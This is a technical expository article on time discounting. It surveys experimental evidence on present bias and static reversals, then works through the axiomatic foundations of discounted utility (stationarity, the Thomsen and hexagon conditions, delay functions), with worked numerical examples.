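Even a reversal towards impatience may not show that a person's preferences are time inconsistent. Suppose a hundred people each think there is a 40 percent chance that they will be short of cash in week 10. Since they will probably not be, all of them plan in week 0 to wait for the $110. When week 10 comes, forty of them need the money and take the $100. All the changes are towards impatience, yet each person has only responded to news, in line with their original preferences. Strack and Taubinsky prove, under several sets of assumptions, that a pattern of choices rules out time consistency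 only if people reverse their original ranking with certainty. They add that experimenters rarely observe this.

### How strong present bias is on average

Economists usually measure present bias by estimating the β of the quasi-hyperbolic function. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) pooled 86 studies in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. They corrected for researchers' tendency to report results that show an effect, and estimated an average β of 0.938 for money (95 percent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias was stronger for work than for money, and stronger still for things people consume.

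These averages can be applied to the choice between $100 now and $110 in a week, assuming linear utility and no other discounting over so short a time. With a β of 0.938 for money, the $110 is worth about $103, so the person waits and does not reverse. A reversal would occur only if the later sum were less than 7 percent larger. With a β of 0.75 for an equivalent pair of non-monetary rewards, the later reward would be worth 82.5 against 100, so the person would reverse, as they would for any later reward less than a third larger.

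Estimates vary widely around the average. In *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021), an earlier version of the work, 57 percent of the estimates of the present-bias parameter for money were significantly below 1, 36 percent were indistinguishable from 1, and 7 percent were above 1, which means extra weight on the future. Present bias was weaker among university students than in the general adult population, so laboratories that rely on students may understate it. Whether the payments were real or imaginary made no significant difference, which gives some support to Thaler's lottery question, where the payments were imaginary.

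Estimates of present bias also depend on how soon the earliest payment arrives. Many experimenters delay even that payment by a few hours or a day, so that collecting it is no easier than collecting the later one. Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela, in *How Soon is Now?*, suspected that this delay hides present bias. They tested 494 people in Kenya and found present bias when they paid same-day rewards straight after the session, but not when they paid them at the end of the business day. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, examined 220 estimates from 28 articles in which people divided a budget between two dates, and also found that for money the delay before the "current" payment affects the estimate. The type of reward explained most of the differences between studies, though it explained less after they corrected for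 selective reporting.

A common explanation for the gap between money and other rewards is that people need not spend money on the day they receive it. A person with savings or a credit card can eat the same dinner tonight whether $100 arrives today or next week, so the payment date is a poor guide to when they enjoy the money. Effort, by contrast, is felt when the work is done. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, in *Working Over Time*, had the same people make choices about both money and work, and found very little time inconsistency for money and considerably more present bias for work. Halevy doubts that the rewards alone account for the difference, because participants made their first decisions about work in the laboratory and the later ones online.

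The explanation also implies that people who spend money as soon as they get it should discount it more like food. Cheung, Tymula and Wang followed 697 high school students from low-income families in China and found strong present bias for both money and food. In an earlier version of that study, the students took 7 percent more money and 4.2 percent more food on the sooner date when they chose on that date than when they chose in advance.

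A β below 1 is evidence that value drops early, as it also does under true hyperbolic discounting, but not that the discount rate keeps falling afterwards.

### Long waits and short waits

Thaler's respondents discounted less per month when the wait was longer. In hyperbolic discounting, this happens because the later months of a long wait are further away and are discounted less. Daniel Read proposed in 2001 that the length of the wait itself might be the cause. Discounting is subadditive if people discount more over a period when they consider it in parts than when they consider it as a whole.

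Under any discount function, the share of value left after 24 months must equal the shares left over each eight-month part multiplied together, since D(8) × D(16)/D(8) × D(24)/D(16) = D(24). To test this, Read asked people about a whole period and about its parts. They discounted more in total over the parts, which no discount function allows. He also compared parts of equal length that began sooner and later, and found no sign that people were more patient about the later ones.

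Suppose a person reduces the value of a reward by 50 percent for any eight-month wait, by 70 percent for a 16-month wait and by 80 percent for a 24-month wait. Their monthly discount rate is 8.7 percent for the eight-month wait and 6.7 percent for the 24-month wait. An experimenter who only lengthens the wait, as Thaler did, will conclude that the rate falls with distance from the present, even though this person's rate for an eight-month wait is the same whenever it starts.

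Subadditivity can also produce static reversals. In *Preferences over Time and under Uncertainty*, al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2021) prove that this can happen even when a person is equally impatient about every wait of the same length, provided they discount each reward back to the present in one step. In their example, a person prefers $55 now to $100 in eight months, which is worth $50 to them now. When both rewards are delayed by 16 months, the $55 is worth $16.50 now and the $100 is worth $20, so the person prefers the $100. If they instead discount the $100 only over the eight months between the two rewards, they choose the $55 both times, so the reversal depends on how they compare the rewards.

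al-Nowaihi and Dhami also report that Dohmen and colleagues found subadditive discounting in large representative samples in 2017, after allowing for risk, the curvature of utility and preferences that change over time. They suggest that dividing a period makes people more aware of time passing. If subadditivity is common, the hyperbola describes people no better than the exponential function does. Both are functions of delay alone, and with subadditive discounting a person's preferences can even run in a circle.

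### Similar amounts and similar dates

Rubinstein doubts that people discount at all in many of these choices. He proposes that they go through a procedure:

1. If one option is both larger and sooner, choose it.
2. If the two options are similar in one respect, either the amounts or the dates, ignore that respect and decide by the other.
3. If neither step settles the matter, use some other criterion.

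A person may take $100 today over $110 next week because the two dates seem different. When the choice is between ten and eleven weeks from now, the dates seem alike, so the person ignores them and takes the $110. This procedure produces the same static reversal as hyperbolic discounting, and Rubinstein looked for choices where their predictions differ.

In Rubinstein's first experiment, 456 students in Tel Aviv and Princeton each answered one of two questions. Of those asked to choose between $467.00 in June 2004 and $607.07 a year later, 55 percent waited. Of those asked to choose between $467.00 on 16 June 2005 and $467.39 the next day, 46 percent waited. Under hyperbolic discounting, with utility that is linear or flattens as money grows, anyone who refuses 39 cents for a day's wait in June 2005 must also refuse it for each earlier day. Over 365 days that comes to $142.35, so the person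 must also refuse $140.07 for the year. The share who wait for the year therefore cannot be larger than the share who wait for the day. Rubinstein explains that $467.00 and $467.39 look the same to the students, so they choose by date.

In the second experiment, 54 percent of the Princeton students preferred $997 on 1 November to $1,000 on 1 December. Only 34 percent accepted the same $3 loss on each of four payments to get each one a month earlier. Someone willing to give up $3 to get the most distant payment a month earlier should be at least as willing to do so for the nearer payments. Yet 19 of the 81 students who answered both questions chose the $997 in the single choice and refused the smaller, earlier payments in the series.

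The third experiment offered discounts on a stereo in return for later delivery. When delivery was due in 60 days, 43 percent refused a $2 discount for waiting one more day. When delivery was due the next day, only 31 percent refused a $120 discount for waiting another 60 days. Both discounts come to $2 per day, and a hyperbolic discounter who refuses that rate for a distant day would also refuse it for every nearer day, and so would refuse the $120.

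These results count against both a constant discount rate and any rate that falls with delay. But the effects are modest. The first experiment found a gap of 9 percentage points between different groups of people, and in the other two, about a quarter of those who answered both questions made the switch that the theory rules out. Similarity explains why wording and round numbers can change some people's choices, but not how most people choose when neither the amounts nor the dates look alike. In those cases, Rubinstein's procedure moves to its last step, which is unspecified.

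### Mistakes in working out what a delayed reward is worth

Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea argue in *Complexity and Time* that much of the hyperbolic pattern arises because delayed rewards are hard to value. Valuing a reward a year away means combining many small losses of value. People who find this hard may settle on answers that vary too little with the length of the wait. They discount too much over short delays and too little over long ones, which looks like hyperbolic discounting.

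One experiment tested whether the errors people make in choices over time also appear when there is no delay. Participants valued a sum that the experimenters would repeatedly shrink by a fixed proportion and then pay immediately. The correct value falls exponentially with the number of steps, and because nobody has to wait, attitudes to waiting can't affect the answer. Participants made the same kinds of error as in choices over time, including steep discounting over few steps and a falling rate over many. Those who made larger errors in this task also departed further from exponential discounting when the delays were real, as did those who were less sure of their answers.

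On this account, a hyperbola can describe the answers people give without describing what they want. This explanation fits Thaler's data well, since the discount rate there falls steeply as the wait gets longer. It explains present bias for work and food less well, because people choose differently as the moment arrives even though the arithmetic is no harder.

### Doubt that the money will come

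A person who does not discount the future may still prefer $100 today to a promise of $110 next week if they think any promised payment has a one in eight chance of never arriving. The promised $110 is worth $96.25 to them, so they take the $100. If both payments are promises, they are worth $87.50 and $96.25, and the person chooses the $110. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β = 0.875 and δ = 1 would make the same choices.

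Experimenters can test for this by delaying the sooner payment too, so that both are promises. According to Halevy, the results are inconclusive and usually fit exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting equally well. As the Kenyan experiment showed, the delay also removes the immediacy that triggers present bias, so a null result can't be used to tell whether present bias or the difference between a payment and a promise was responsible.

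In his main experiment, Halevy tried to reduce the doubt by having some students take part a week after their classmates, once they had seen some of them collect their money. Their average answers did not differ significantly from the other students'. Doubt that eased between week 0 and week 4 may still explain the choices of some of the 15 students who violated stationarity but kept to their plans. Eight of the 15 had been more patient about the distant payments and seven had been less patient. Halevy suggests that the seven expected to miss tutorials towards the end of term.

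Uncertainty in the experiment can also hide present bias. Experimenters commonly carry out only one of a participant's many choices, drawn at random, so even an "immediate" reward is uncertain when the participant chooses it. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days before the workday with choices made just before the work started. Present bias was far greater when the immediate consequence was certain. If that holds more widely, the pooled estimates of β are too close to 1 and partly reflect a preference for certainty.

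## Discounted utility for dated outcomes

Most researchers who run these experiments assume that people value a dated outcome by the formula D(t)u(x), and they use participants' answers to estimate D. Fishburn and Rubinstein (1982), in *Time Preference*, asked which preferences the formula can represent. They set out axioms, which are conditions on the choices a person makes at a single moment, without assuming any utility or discount function, and proved that anyone who meets the axioms chooses as if maximising D(t)u(x).

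### Four axioms and a present equivalent

Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Choice Over Time*, present the axioms for outcomes that are amounts of money from zero up. The first four are:

- **Weak order.** The person can compare any two dated outcomes, and the comparisons are transitive. Someone who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, finds A at least as good as C.
- **Monotonicity.** On any given date, more money is better.
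- **Continuity.** A strict preference survives small enough changes in the amounts and dates.
- **Impatience.** A positive amount is better sooner than later. The date of a zero amount makes no difference, so zero is a neutral outcome.

If the amounts run without gaps, these axioms give every dated outcome a present equivalent, which is an immediate amount that is exactly as good. For example, $100 in week 4 is worse than $100 now by impatience, and better than nothing in week 4 by monotonicity. Nothing in week 4 is as good as nothing now because zero is neutral. As an immediate amount rises from $0 to $100, it must therefore pass through one that is exactly as good as $100 in week 4.

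Ranking dated outcomes by their present equivalents represents the preferences, but the representation need not have the form D(t)u(x). The four axioms allow $100 to lose half its value over four weeks while $50 loses two thirds. Fishburn and Rubinstein exclude this by adding a fifth axiom, which is stationarity in one theorem and the Thomsen condition in another.

### Stationarity gives the exponential formula

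Stationarity rules out static reversals. If a person's preferences satisfy stationarity and the first four axioms, then for any δ between 0 and 1 there is a continuous, increasing utility function u, with u(0) = 0, such that δ^t u(x) represents those preferences.

If dates can take any value, one can prove this by expressing every dated outcome as a delay of the same prize, say $100. For each smaller amount x, let w(x) be the delay after which the $100 is exactly as good as x now. Such a delay always exists, because if the present equivalent of the $100 levelled off at some positive amount as the delay grew, the person would be just as happy to get that amount later as now, which contradicts impatience. For an amount above $100, w(x) is negative, and its absolute value is the delay after which that amount is exactly as good as $100 now.

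Suppose $100 in ten weeks is as good as $50 now, so that w(50) = 10. By stationarity, $50 in week 3 is as good as $100 in week 13. In general, x at date t is as good as $100 at date w(x) + t. Every choice between dated outcomes therefore amounts to a choice between dates for the same $100, and by impatience the person takes the earlier date.

Raising any δ between 0 and 1 to the power of this date, w(x) + t, gives the exponential formula. Since δ^(w(x) + t) = δ^t × δ^w(x), the utility function is u(x) = δ^w(x). Any such δ works, because each gives a higher value to an earlier date. Manzini and Mariotti note that one could equally describe the person as subtracting the waiting time t from a score for the amount, here −w(x), which gives −w(x) − t. Both formulas give the same ranking, so choices between dated outcomes do not show whether a person multiplies or subtracts.

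*Intertemporal preferences*, a set of lecture slides, gives a similar proof for dates that come only in whole periods. Let f(x) be the present equivalent of x one period from now. By stationarity, the present equivalent of x after t periods is f applied t times to x. Suppose the best prize is $100, with f(100) = 90 and f(90) = 82. The utility curve between $90 and $100 can be any increasing curve that falls by a factor of δ from $100 to $90. The rule u(f(x)) = δu(x) then gives the curve between $82 and $90, and so on down to zero. Fixing δ therefore determines u up to a constant factor when dates can take any value, but not when they are whole periods.

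Fishburn and Rubinstein did not defend stationarity as a description of human psychology. Manzini and Mariotti quote them as saying they knew of "no persuasive argument" for it. Experimenters have also found static reversals, which violate stationarity directly.

### The Thomsen condition allows any falling discount function

The Thomsen condition concerns three amounts and three dates. Suppose a person finds (x, t) exactly as good as (y, s), and also finds (y, r) exactly as good as (z, t). The condition requires this person to be indifferent between (x, r) and (z, s) too. The hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.25 per week and linear utility satisfies it. This person's weights at weeks 0, 4 and 12 are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which produce three indifferences:

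1. $25 in week 4 is as good as $50 in week 12.
2. $50 now is as good as $100 in week 4.
3. $25 now is as good as $100 in week 12.

In the first indifference, a rise from $25 to $50 compensates for moving from week 4 to week 12. In the second, a rise from $50 to $100 compensates for moving from now to week 4. The Thomsen condition then requires that a rise from $25 to $100 compensate for moving from now to week 12. If the smaller rise had gone with the earlier wait, transitivity alone would imply this, since $25 now would be as good as $50 in week 4, which would be as good as $100 in week 12. The Thomsen condition requires the same result with the two rises swapped.

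Anyone who maximises D(t)u(x) satisfies the condition. The first two indifferences give D(t)u(x) = D(s)u(y) and D(r)u(y) = D(t)u(z). Multiplying these equations and cancelling D(t)u(y) gives D(r)u(x) = D(s)u(z).

Stationarity implies the Thomsen condition, as one can show by shifting dates:

1. Start with (x, t) ~ (y, s) and put both off by r, which gives (x, t + r) ~ (y, s + r).
2. Start with (y, r) ~ (z, t) and put both off by s, which gives (y, s + r) ~ (z, t + s).
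3. By transitivity, (x, t + r) ~ (z, t + s).
4. Bring both forward by t, which gives (x, r) ~ (z, s).

The reverse does not hold, since the hyperbolic discounter satisfies the Thomsen condition and violates stationarity.

Fishburn and Rubinstein's second theorem replaces stationarity with this weaker condition. If amounts and dates both vary continuously, the five axioms imply that D(t)u(x) represents the person's preferences, where u is continuous and increasing with u(0) = 0, and D is continuous, positive and decreasing. The theorem places no other restriction on D, and any preferences represented this way satisfy the axioms.

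The hyperbola 1/(1 + kt) is one such D. The discounter who switches from $100 to $110 when both are put off by ten weeks therefore satisfies all the axioms of the second theorem. Manzini and Mariotti call the reversal a "soft" anomaly because economists can accommodate it by changing the formula and keeping the more basic assumption that preferences are transitive.

The second theorem also covers people who reverse in the opposite direction. *One-Switch Discount Functions* (Anchugina, 2017) studies D(t) = (1 + ct)e^(−rt) with c ≤ r, a function whose discount rate rises with delay. With c = r = 0.25 per week and linear utility, $110 in a week is worth $107.09 now, so the person waits for it rather than taking $100 now. If both rewards are delayed by ten more weeks, the $100 is worth $28.73 now and the $110 only $26.37, so the person prefers the $100.

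The theorem does not cover the quasi-hyperbolic function if dates can take any value, because the function's weight drops from 1 to β as soon as there is any delay, which violates continuity. The formula D(t)u(x) still represents a quasi-hyperbolic discounter's preferences, but one cannot derive it from these axioms.

On introspection, Manzini and Mariotti do not find the Thomsen condition much more compelling than stationarity. But it is logically much weaker, so static reversals are not evidence against it. It fails if the share of value lost by waiting depends on the size of the reward, as in the example where a wait takes away half the value of $100 but two thirds of the value of $50.

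### The hexagon condition and the proof

Bleichrodt, Kothiyal and colleagues (2013), in *Compound Invariance Implies Prospect Theory for Simple Prospects*, derive the product formula from a condition that by itself is slightly weaker than Thomsen's. The grid below illustrates the condition with three amounts and three dates. Its entries are present equivalents for the same hyperbolic discounter.

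| | Week 0 | Week 4 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $50 | $25 |
| $50 | $50 | $25 | $12.50 |
| $25 | $25 | $12.50 | $6.25 |

The entries on each diagonal from lower left to upper right are equal, so the person is indifferent between the outcomes on it. The top-left and bottom-right cells do not matter. The other six cells around the edge form a hexagon centred on $50 in week 4. The hexagon condition requires that if the person is indifferent along the two shorter diagonals and the lower half of the middle one, they are also indifferent along its upper half. Here, that means $50 in week 4 is as good as $100 in week 12.

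The Thomsen condition implies the hexagon condition. Applied to the two shorter diagonals, it makes $25 now as good as $100 in week 12. Since $25 now is also as good as $50 in week 4, transitivity makes $50 in week 4 as good as $100 in week 12. Bleichrodt and colleagues show that the hexagon condition for positive amounts is enough for the product formula if the other axioms hold and the amounts and dates have no gaps.

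Leaving out the zero amount, we first build a scale on which values add. In the grid, the rise from $25 to $50 compensates for the wait from week 0 to week 4, so each counts as one unit. The rise from $50 to $100 compensates for the same wait, so it is also one unit. The wait from week 4 to week 12 offsets the rise from $25 to $50, so it is one unit too. Continuing this way puts $25, $50, $100 and $200 at one-unit steps, and likewise weeks 0, 4, 12 and 28. The hexagon condition guarantees that the count is the same whichever rise or wait is used to measure it. Smaller steps fill in the remaining amounts and dates, and the person ranks dated outcomes by units of money minus units of waiting.

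The second step turns the difference into a product by taking powers. In the example, each unit is a doubling of the amount, so an amount x is log₂(x/25) units above $25, and a delay t subtracts log₂(1 + 0.25t) units. Raising 2 to the difference gives (x/25)/(1 + 0.25t), which is the hyperbolic formula.

Third, we bring back the zero amount with u(0) = 0. For u to be continuous there, utility must approach zero as the amount does. Suppose we start with any positive amount and repeatedly replace it with the present equivalent of receiving it in four weeks. Each replacement multiplies the utility by D(4) < 1, so the utilities shrink towards zero.

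### Assumptions about waiting that already imply the product

To choose a formula for D, researchers usually assume discounted utility and then add a condition on how impatience changes with delay. Bleichrodt and colleagues use the hexagon condition to show that some of these conditions imply discounted utility by themselves, so assuming it separately is redundant.

The argument uses midpoints between dates. For the hyperbolic discounter above, week 4 is the midpoint of weeks 0 and 12, because a rise from $25 to $50 compensates for the wait from week 0 to week 4 and also for the wait from week 4 to week 12. In a product formula, this means that D(4)² = D(0)D(12). The hexagon condition requires the midpoint to be the same when measured with a different pair of amounts, such as $50 and $100. A person discounts exponentially exactly when the midpoint of two dates is always their ordinary average,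 which for weeks 0 and 12 is week 6.

One of the added conditions is unit invariance, under which a midpoint remains a midpoint when all the dates are multiplied by the same factor. If week 3 is the midpoint of weeks 0 and 12 measured with one pair of amounts, then week 1.5 must be the midpoint of weeks 0 and 6 measured with another. When the factor is 1, this is the hexagon condition, so unit invariance implies the product formula, given the basic axioms. It also implies that, when the present is among the possible dates, D(t) = e^(−rt^c) for some positive r and c. The discount rate is constant if c = 1, falls with delay if c is less than 1, and rises if c is more than 1. The paper favours this family over the hyperbolas because it can also describe people whose discount rate rises.

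Bleichrodt, Prelec and Wakker, three of the paper's four authors, had each assumed discounted utility alongside this kind of condition in earlier work. The theorem also means that researchers can't keep unit invariance and let r depend on the amount, which they might want to do because many experiments find lower discount rates for larger sums. A person who satisfies unit invariance and the basic axioms values time and money separately.

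The simple hyperbola does not satisfy unit invariance. With k = 0.25, the midpoint of weeks 0 and 12 is week 4, so unit invariance would require the midpoint of weeks 0 and 6 to be week 2, but it is about week 2.3. Singling out the hyperbola requires a different condition.

### The condition that gives a hyperbola

Suppose x now is as good as y after a delay of s. If we put x off until date t, how far must we put off y to keep the two equally good? An exponential discounter's answer is s + t, because both rewards move by the same amount. Anyone with decreasing impatience gives a later date. Loewenstein and Prelec assumed that this date rises in a straight line with t, and together with discounted utility this is enough to derive the generalised hyperbola:

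1. Since x now is as good as y after s, u(x) = D(s)u(y).
2. Let s + mt be the date at which y is as good as x at date t, where m is a constant for this pair of rewards. Then D(t)u(x) = D(s + mt)u(y), and by step 1, D(s)D(t) = D(s + mt).
3. Swapping s and t leaves D(s)D(t) unchanged. So if n is the constant for a pair of rewards whose first delay is t, then t + ns = s + mt, which rearranges to (m − 1)/s = (n − 1)/t. This ratio must be the same for every pair. Call it α. Then m = 1 + αs, and the date in step 2 is s + t + αst.
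4. Since 1 + α(s + t + αst) = (1 + αs)(1 + αt), the logarithm of 1 + αt behaves like a clock on which the delays s and t add up to the date in step 3. Measured on this clock, D turns sums of delays into products of weights, and only an exponential function does that.
5. D(t) is therefore e^(−c ln(1 + αt)) for some positive c, which equals (1 + αt)^(−c). Writing c as β/α gives the generalised hyperbola, (1 + αt)^(−β/α).

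If α = 0, the clock is ordinary time and D is exponential.

Loewenstein and Prelec wrote only that m depends on the two rewards. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami count this as an error, since m must equal 1 + αs. But for any one person the two rewards determine s, so m can depend on the rewards as Loewenstein and Prelec supposed. Step 3 gives the form of that dependence, which their condition left out.

The hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.25 has α = k and is indifferent between $50 now and $100 in week 4. If we delay the $50 until week t, the $100 must move to week 4 + 2t to preserve the indifference. For t = 4 this is week 12, as in the grid.

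al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2014), in *Foundations and Properties of Time Discount Functions*, call the date at which y catches up with x the delay function. They prove that a continuous discount function satisfies stationarity exactly when its delay function is s + t. Each family of discount functions has its own delay function. The examples below all take s = 4 and t = 4.

| Discount function | Date at which y is as good as x at date t | Example | Date in the example |
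|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | s + t | any δ | 8 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | s + t + (ln β)/(ln δ) | β = 0.81, δ = 0.9 | 10 |
| Generalised hyperbolic | s + t + αst | α = 0.25 | 12 |
| e^(−rt^c) | (s^c + t^c)^(1/c) | c = 0.5 | 16 |

An experimenter can find these dates by asking people which dated outcomes they are indifferent between, without measuring utility. A date later than s + t shows decreasing impatience but does not show that D is a hyperbola, since the last three functions in the table all produce such a date. *A note on generalized hyperbolic discounting* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2006) proves that decreasing impatience alone is not enough to derive the generalised hyperbola.

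### What choices between dated outcomes leave open

The table omits the parameter β of the generalised hyperbola and the rate r in e^(−rt^c) because the delay functions do not depend on them. Choices between dated outcomes cannot determine either one, because raising D and u to the same positive power changes no choice.

Bleichrodt and colleagues show that D and u can be changed only by raising both to the same power c and multiplying either by a constant. On the additive scale from the proof, one can choose only the zero points and the unit. The zero points become the constant factors, and the unit becomes the power c. Setting D(0) = 1 removes the factor on D. Some statements of the theorem mention the factors but omit the power, including the one in the appendix to Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2016), *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience*.

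Manzini and Mariotti think economists often neglect that δ is arbitrary. Because it is arbitrary, comparing two people's δs does not show which of them is more patient. Suppose Ann has δ = 0.95 per year and values money by its square root, while Bob has δ = 0.92 and linear utility. Ann has the higher δ, but she needs $110.80 next year to give up $100 now, whereas Bob needs only $108.70. Squaring Ann's utility and discount functions leaves her preferences unchanged but gives her linear utility and a δ of about 0.90, which is lower than Bob's and correctly indicates that she is less patient.

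Choices between dated outcomes cannot distinguish the hyperbolic discount function 1/(1 + kt) from its square. The discounter with square-root utility, who switches from $100 to $110 at about sixteen and a half weeks, makes the same choices as someone with linear utility and the discount function 1/(1 + kt)². An experimenter who assumes linear utility would therefore report a generalised hyperbola for a person whose discount function may be the simple hyperbola. The choices do determine k, because it is the α in the delay function.

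Anchugina and colleagues recall a known result that a person with discounted utility has decreasing impatience exactly when the logarithm of D is convex, meaning that it falls less and less steeply. Raising D to the power c only multiplies this logarithm by c, so it still cannot make an exponential discounter look hyperbolic.

Determining c requires choices in which a person can receive more than one positive outcome. Bleichrodt and colleagues point out that a single such indifference is enough, for example one involving a lottery with two prizes. Choices between streams of several payments also determine c, if the person adds up the discounted utilities.

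### Preferences that are almost stationary

Few people satisfy stationarity exactly. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, by Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique, contains three results on how much a small violation matters.

The first result assumes linear utility and dates in whole periods. Suppose a person with discount function D is indifferent between x at date t and y at date t + s. Stationarity requires the person to be indifferent between x now and y after s periods. If they are not, multiplying y by D(s + t)/(D(s)D(t)) makes them indifferent. If this factor stays between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε for all s and t, there is an exponential function γ^t whose logarithm never differs from that of D(t) by more than ε. When ε is 0.07, the two functions are within about 7 percent of each other at every date.

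Quasi-hyperbolic discounters meet this condition. Their factor is 1/β for any two future delays, or 1.066 at the pooled estimate of β = 0.938 for money. At that estimate, their weights are 6.2 percent below δ^t at every future date.

Hyperbolic discounters do not meet this condition for any positive k, because their factor, (1 + ks)(1 + kt)/(1 + k(s + t)), grows without limit as s and t increase. With k = 0.25 per week, the factor is 2.04 when s and t are both ten weeks. With k = 0.001 per week, a person looks nearly stationary over short periods. The factor is then only 1.13 for two delays of ten years, but 3.37 for two delays of a century. An exponential function can approximate a hyperbola over a limited period but not over an unlimited one.

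In the second result, the factor may differ from 1 by at most a constant multiple of D(s + t), so the permitted violation shrinks as the later reward loses value. If D also falls to zero, it must be exactly exponential.

The third result measures the violation in time, and it assumes neither linear utility nor a product formula. Suppose an amount x now is as good as the best reward after a delay s. If we put off x by t, we must put off the best reward by a further t, give or take ε, to keep the two equally good. A hyperbolic discounter breaks this bound too, because the delay needed beyond s + t is αst, which has no limit. For people who stay within the bound, Chambers and Echenique prove that some utility function for dated outcomes lies close to a stationary one. The proof needs a further axiom that limits how quickly a reward can lose value as its delay grows, and they consider this axiom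 the most questionable of their assumptions.

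## Whether a connected outcome space with a neutral outcome is enough

Four of Fishburn and Rubinstein's five axioms describe an orderly, impatient person with continuous preferences. The fifth, the Thomsen condition, yields the product formula D(t)u(x) but is harder to justify than the others. It is still needed when the outcome space is connected and contains a neutral outcome. Even if outcomes run without gaps from a neutral zero, a person can satisfy the first four axioms and have preferences that no formula D(t)u(x) represents.

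### A present equivalent for every reward

The argument that every delayed sum of money has a present equivalent extends to other outcomes. If y is better than the neutral outcome 0, then (y, t) again ranks strictly between the immediate outcomes (0, 0) and (y, 0).

Connectedness guarantees that some immediate outcome is exactly as good as (y, t). The proof uses two sets of immediate outcomes, those at least as good as (y, t) and those no better than it.

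1. Every outcome belongs to at least one group, because the person can compare any two options.
2. Neither group is empty, since y belongs to the better group and 0 to the worse one.
3. Both groups are closed, because preferences are continuous. If a series of outcomes in one group gets closer and closer to some outcome, that outcome is in the group too.
4. A connected space does not divide into two non-empty closed groups with no member in common. Some outcome x is therefore in both, which means that (x, 0) ~ (y, t).

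This x is the present equivalent of (y, t). Only the immediate outcome varies in this argument, so it holds even if payments can be made only at whole-week intervals. It also holds for quasi-hyperbolic discounters, whose weights drop abruptly after the present. With β = 0.8, δ = 0.99 and linear utility, $100 in a week is as good as $79.20 now.

### A discount function for each amount

Present equivalents lead to a kind of discounted utility. For any continuous, increasing utility function u with u(0) = 0, we can define the value of (y, t) as the utility of its present equivalent. Dividing this value by u(y) gives a discount factor D(y, t), so the value equals D(y, t)u(y). For example, if $100 in week 4 is as good as $50 now, the factor is 0.5 with linear utility and 0.71 with square-root utility. The factor is 1 when there is no delay and falls as the delay grows.

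In *Delay Functions as the Foundation of Time Preference*, Ericson and Noor (2015) call this formula general discounted utility. They also assume that any reward, if delayed long enough, becomes worse than any smaller immediate reward, so D(y, t) falls to zero. The formula fits all preferences that satisfy their axioms, so it predicts nothing beyond the axioms.

Since u is arbitrary, the same preferences can have formulas that look very different. The hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.25 per week and linear utility ranks dated outcomes by x/(1 + 0.25t), where x is in hundreds of dollars. Replacing each value v with e^(−1/v) leaves the ranking unchanged, because e^(−1/v) rises with v. The new formula is e^(−(1 + 0.25t)/x) = e^(−1/x) × e^(−0.25t/x). The first factor is a utility function, and the second is exponential discounting at a rate of 0.25/x per week. This rate is constant over time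 but depends on the amount: it is 25 percent a week for $100 and about 23 percent for $110.

The hyperbolic discounter therefore makes the same choices between dated outcomes as someone who discounts each amount exponentially, at a lower rate for larger amounts. Ericson and Noor show that the same is true of every generalised hyperbola. They point out that hyperbolic discounting suggests a problem of self-control, while slower discounting of larger amounts suggests that people pay more attention to larger rewards.

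In this example, one can also write the preferences as D(t)u(x), where D depends only on time. The first four axioms do not guarantee a representation of this form.

### A preference that no D(t)u(x) represents

Suppose a person values x hundred dollars received after t years at V(x, t) = x·e^(−t/(1 + x)). The discount rate for an amount x is 1/(1 + x), which doesn't change with delay. It is 50 percent a year for $100 and 33 percent for $200.

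This person satisfies the first four axioms. V ranks all dated outcomes and is continuous. It rises with the amount, because a larger x increases the reward and also slows its discounting. It falls with delay for every positive amount. When x is zero, V is zero at every date, so zero is a neutral outcome. The outcomes are all amounts from zero up, which form a connected space.

Since V(x, 0) = x, the formula gives present equivalents directly:

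| Reward | Share of value kept | Present equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| $100 in one year | 0.607 | $60.65 |
| $100 in four years | 0.135 | $13.53 |
| $60.65 in four years | 0.083 | $5.03 |
| $13.53 in one year | 0.414 | $5.61 |

If some D(t)u(x) represented these preferences, the top two rows would mean that u(60.65) = D(1)u(100) and u(13.53) = D(4)u(100). Multiplying the first equation by D(4) and the second by D(1) makes both right-hand sides D(1)D(4)u(100), so $60.65 in four years would be exactly as good as $13.53 in one year. But the person prefers the $13.53, so no D and u can represent these preferences. The Thomsen condition requires the same indifference, so the person violates it.

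The delay function from the previous section gives how long we must delay a larger reward to match a delay in a smaller one. Ericson and Noor turn this into a test. Here, $60.65 now is as good as $100 in one year. If we delay the $60.65 by a year, we must delay the $100 by a further 1.245 years to keep the two equally good. Similarly, $13.53 now is as good as $100 in four years, and if we delay the $13.53 by a year, we must delay the $100 by a further 1.762 years.

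These delay functions are straight lines, and Ericson and Noor prove that D(t)u(x) fits such functions only if the excess over one year is proportional to the initial wait. An excess of 0.245 for a one-year wait would require 0.980 for a four-year wait, but the actual excess is 0.762. An experimenter could find this violation by asking only about delays, without measuring utility.

V belongs to the family e^(−r(x)t^c)U(x), which Bleichrodt and colleagues give as an example of a formula that does not separate the value of time from the value of money.

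*Temporal neutrality implies exponential temporal discounting* describes exponential discounted utility as essentially the axioms of expected utility theory plus stationarity. A person who gives up only stationarity does not necessarily have preferences that discounted utility can represent, even with a different discount function. If the person above ranks gambles by the expected value of V, they satisfy the axioms of expected utility and violate stationarity, but no D(t)u(x) represents their preferences.

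### Reversals without a falling discount rate

The same person shows static reversals. Offered $100 now or $200 in three years, they take the $100, since the $200 is worth only $73.58 to them now. If both rewards are delayed by ten years, the $100 is worth $0.67 to them now and the $200 is worth $2.62, so they prefer the $200. Their preference switches when the $100 is about 1.84 years away.

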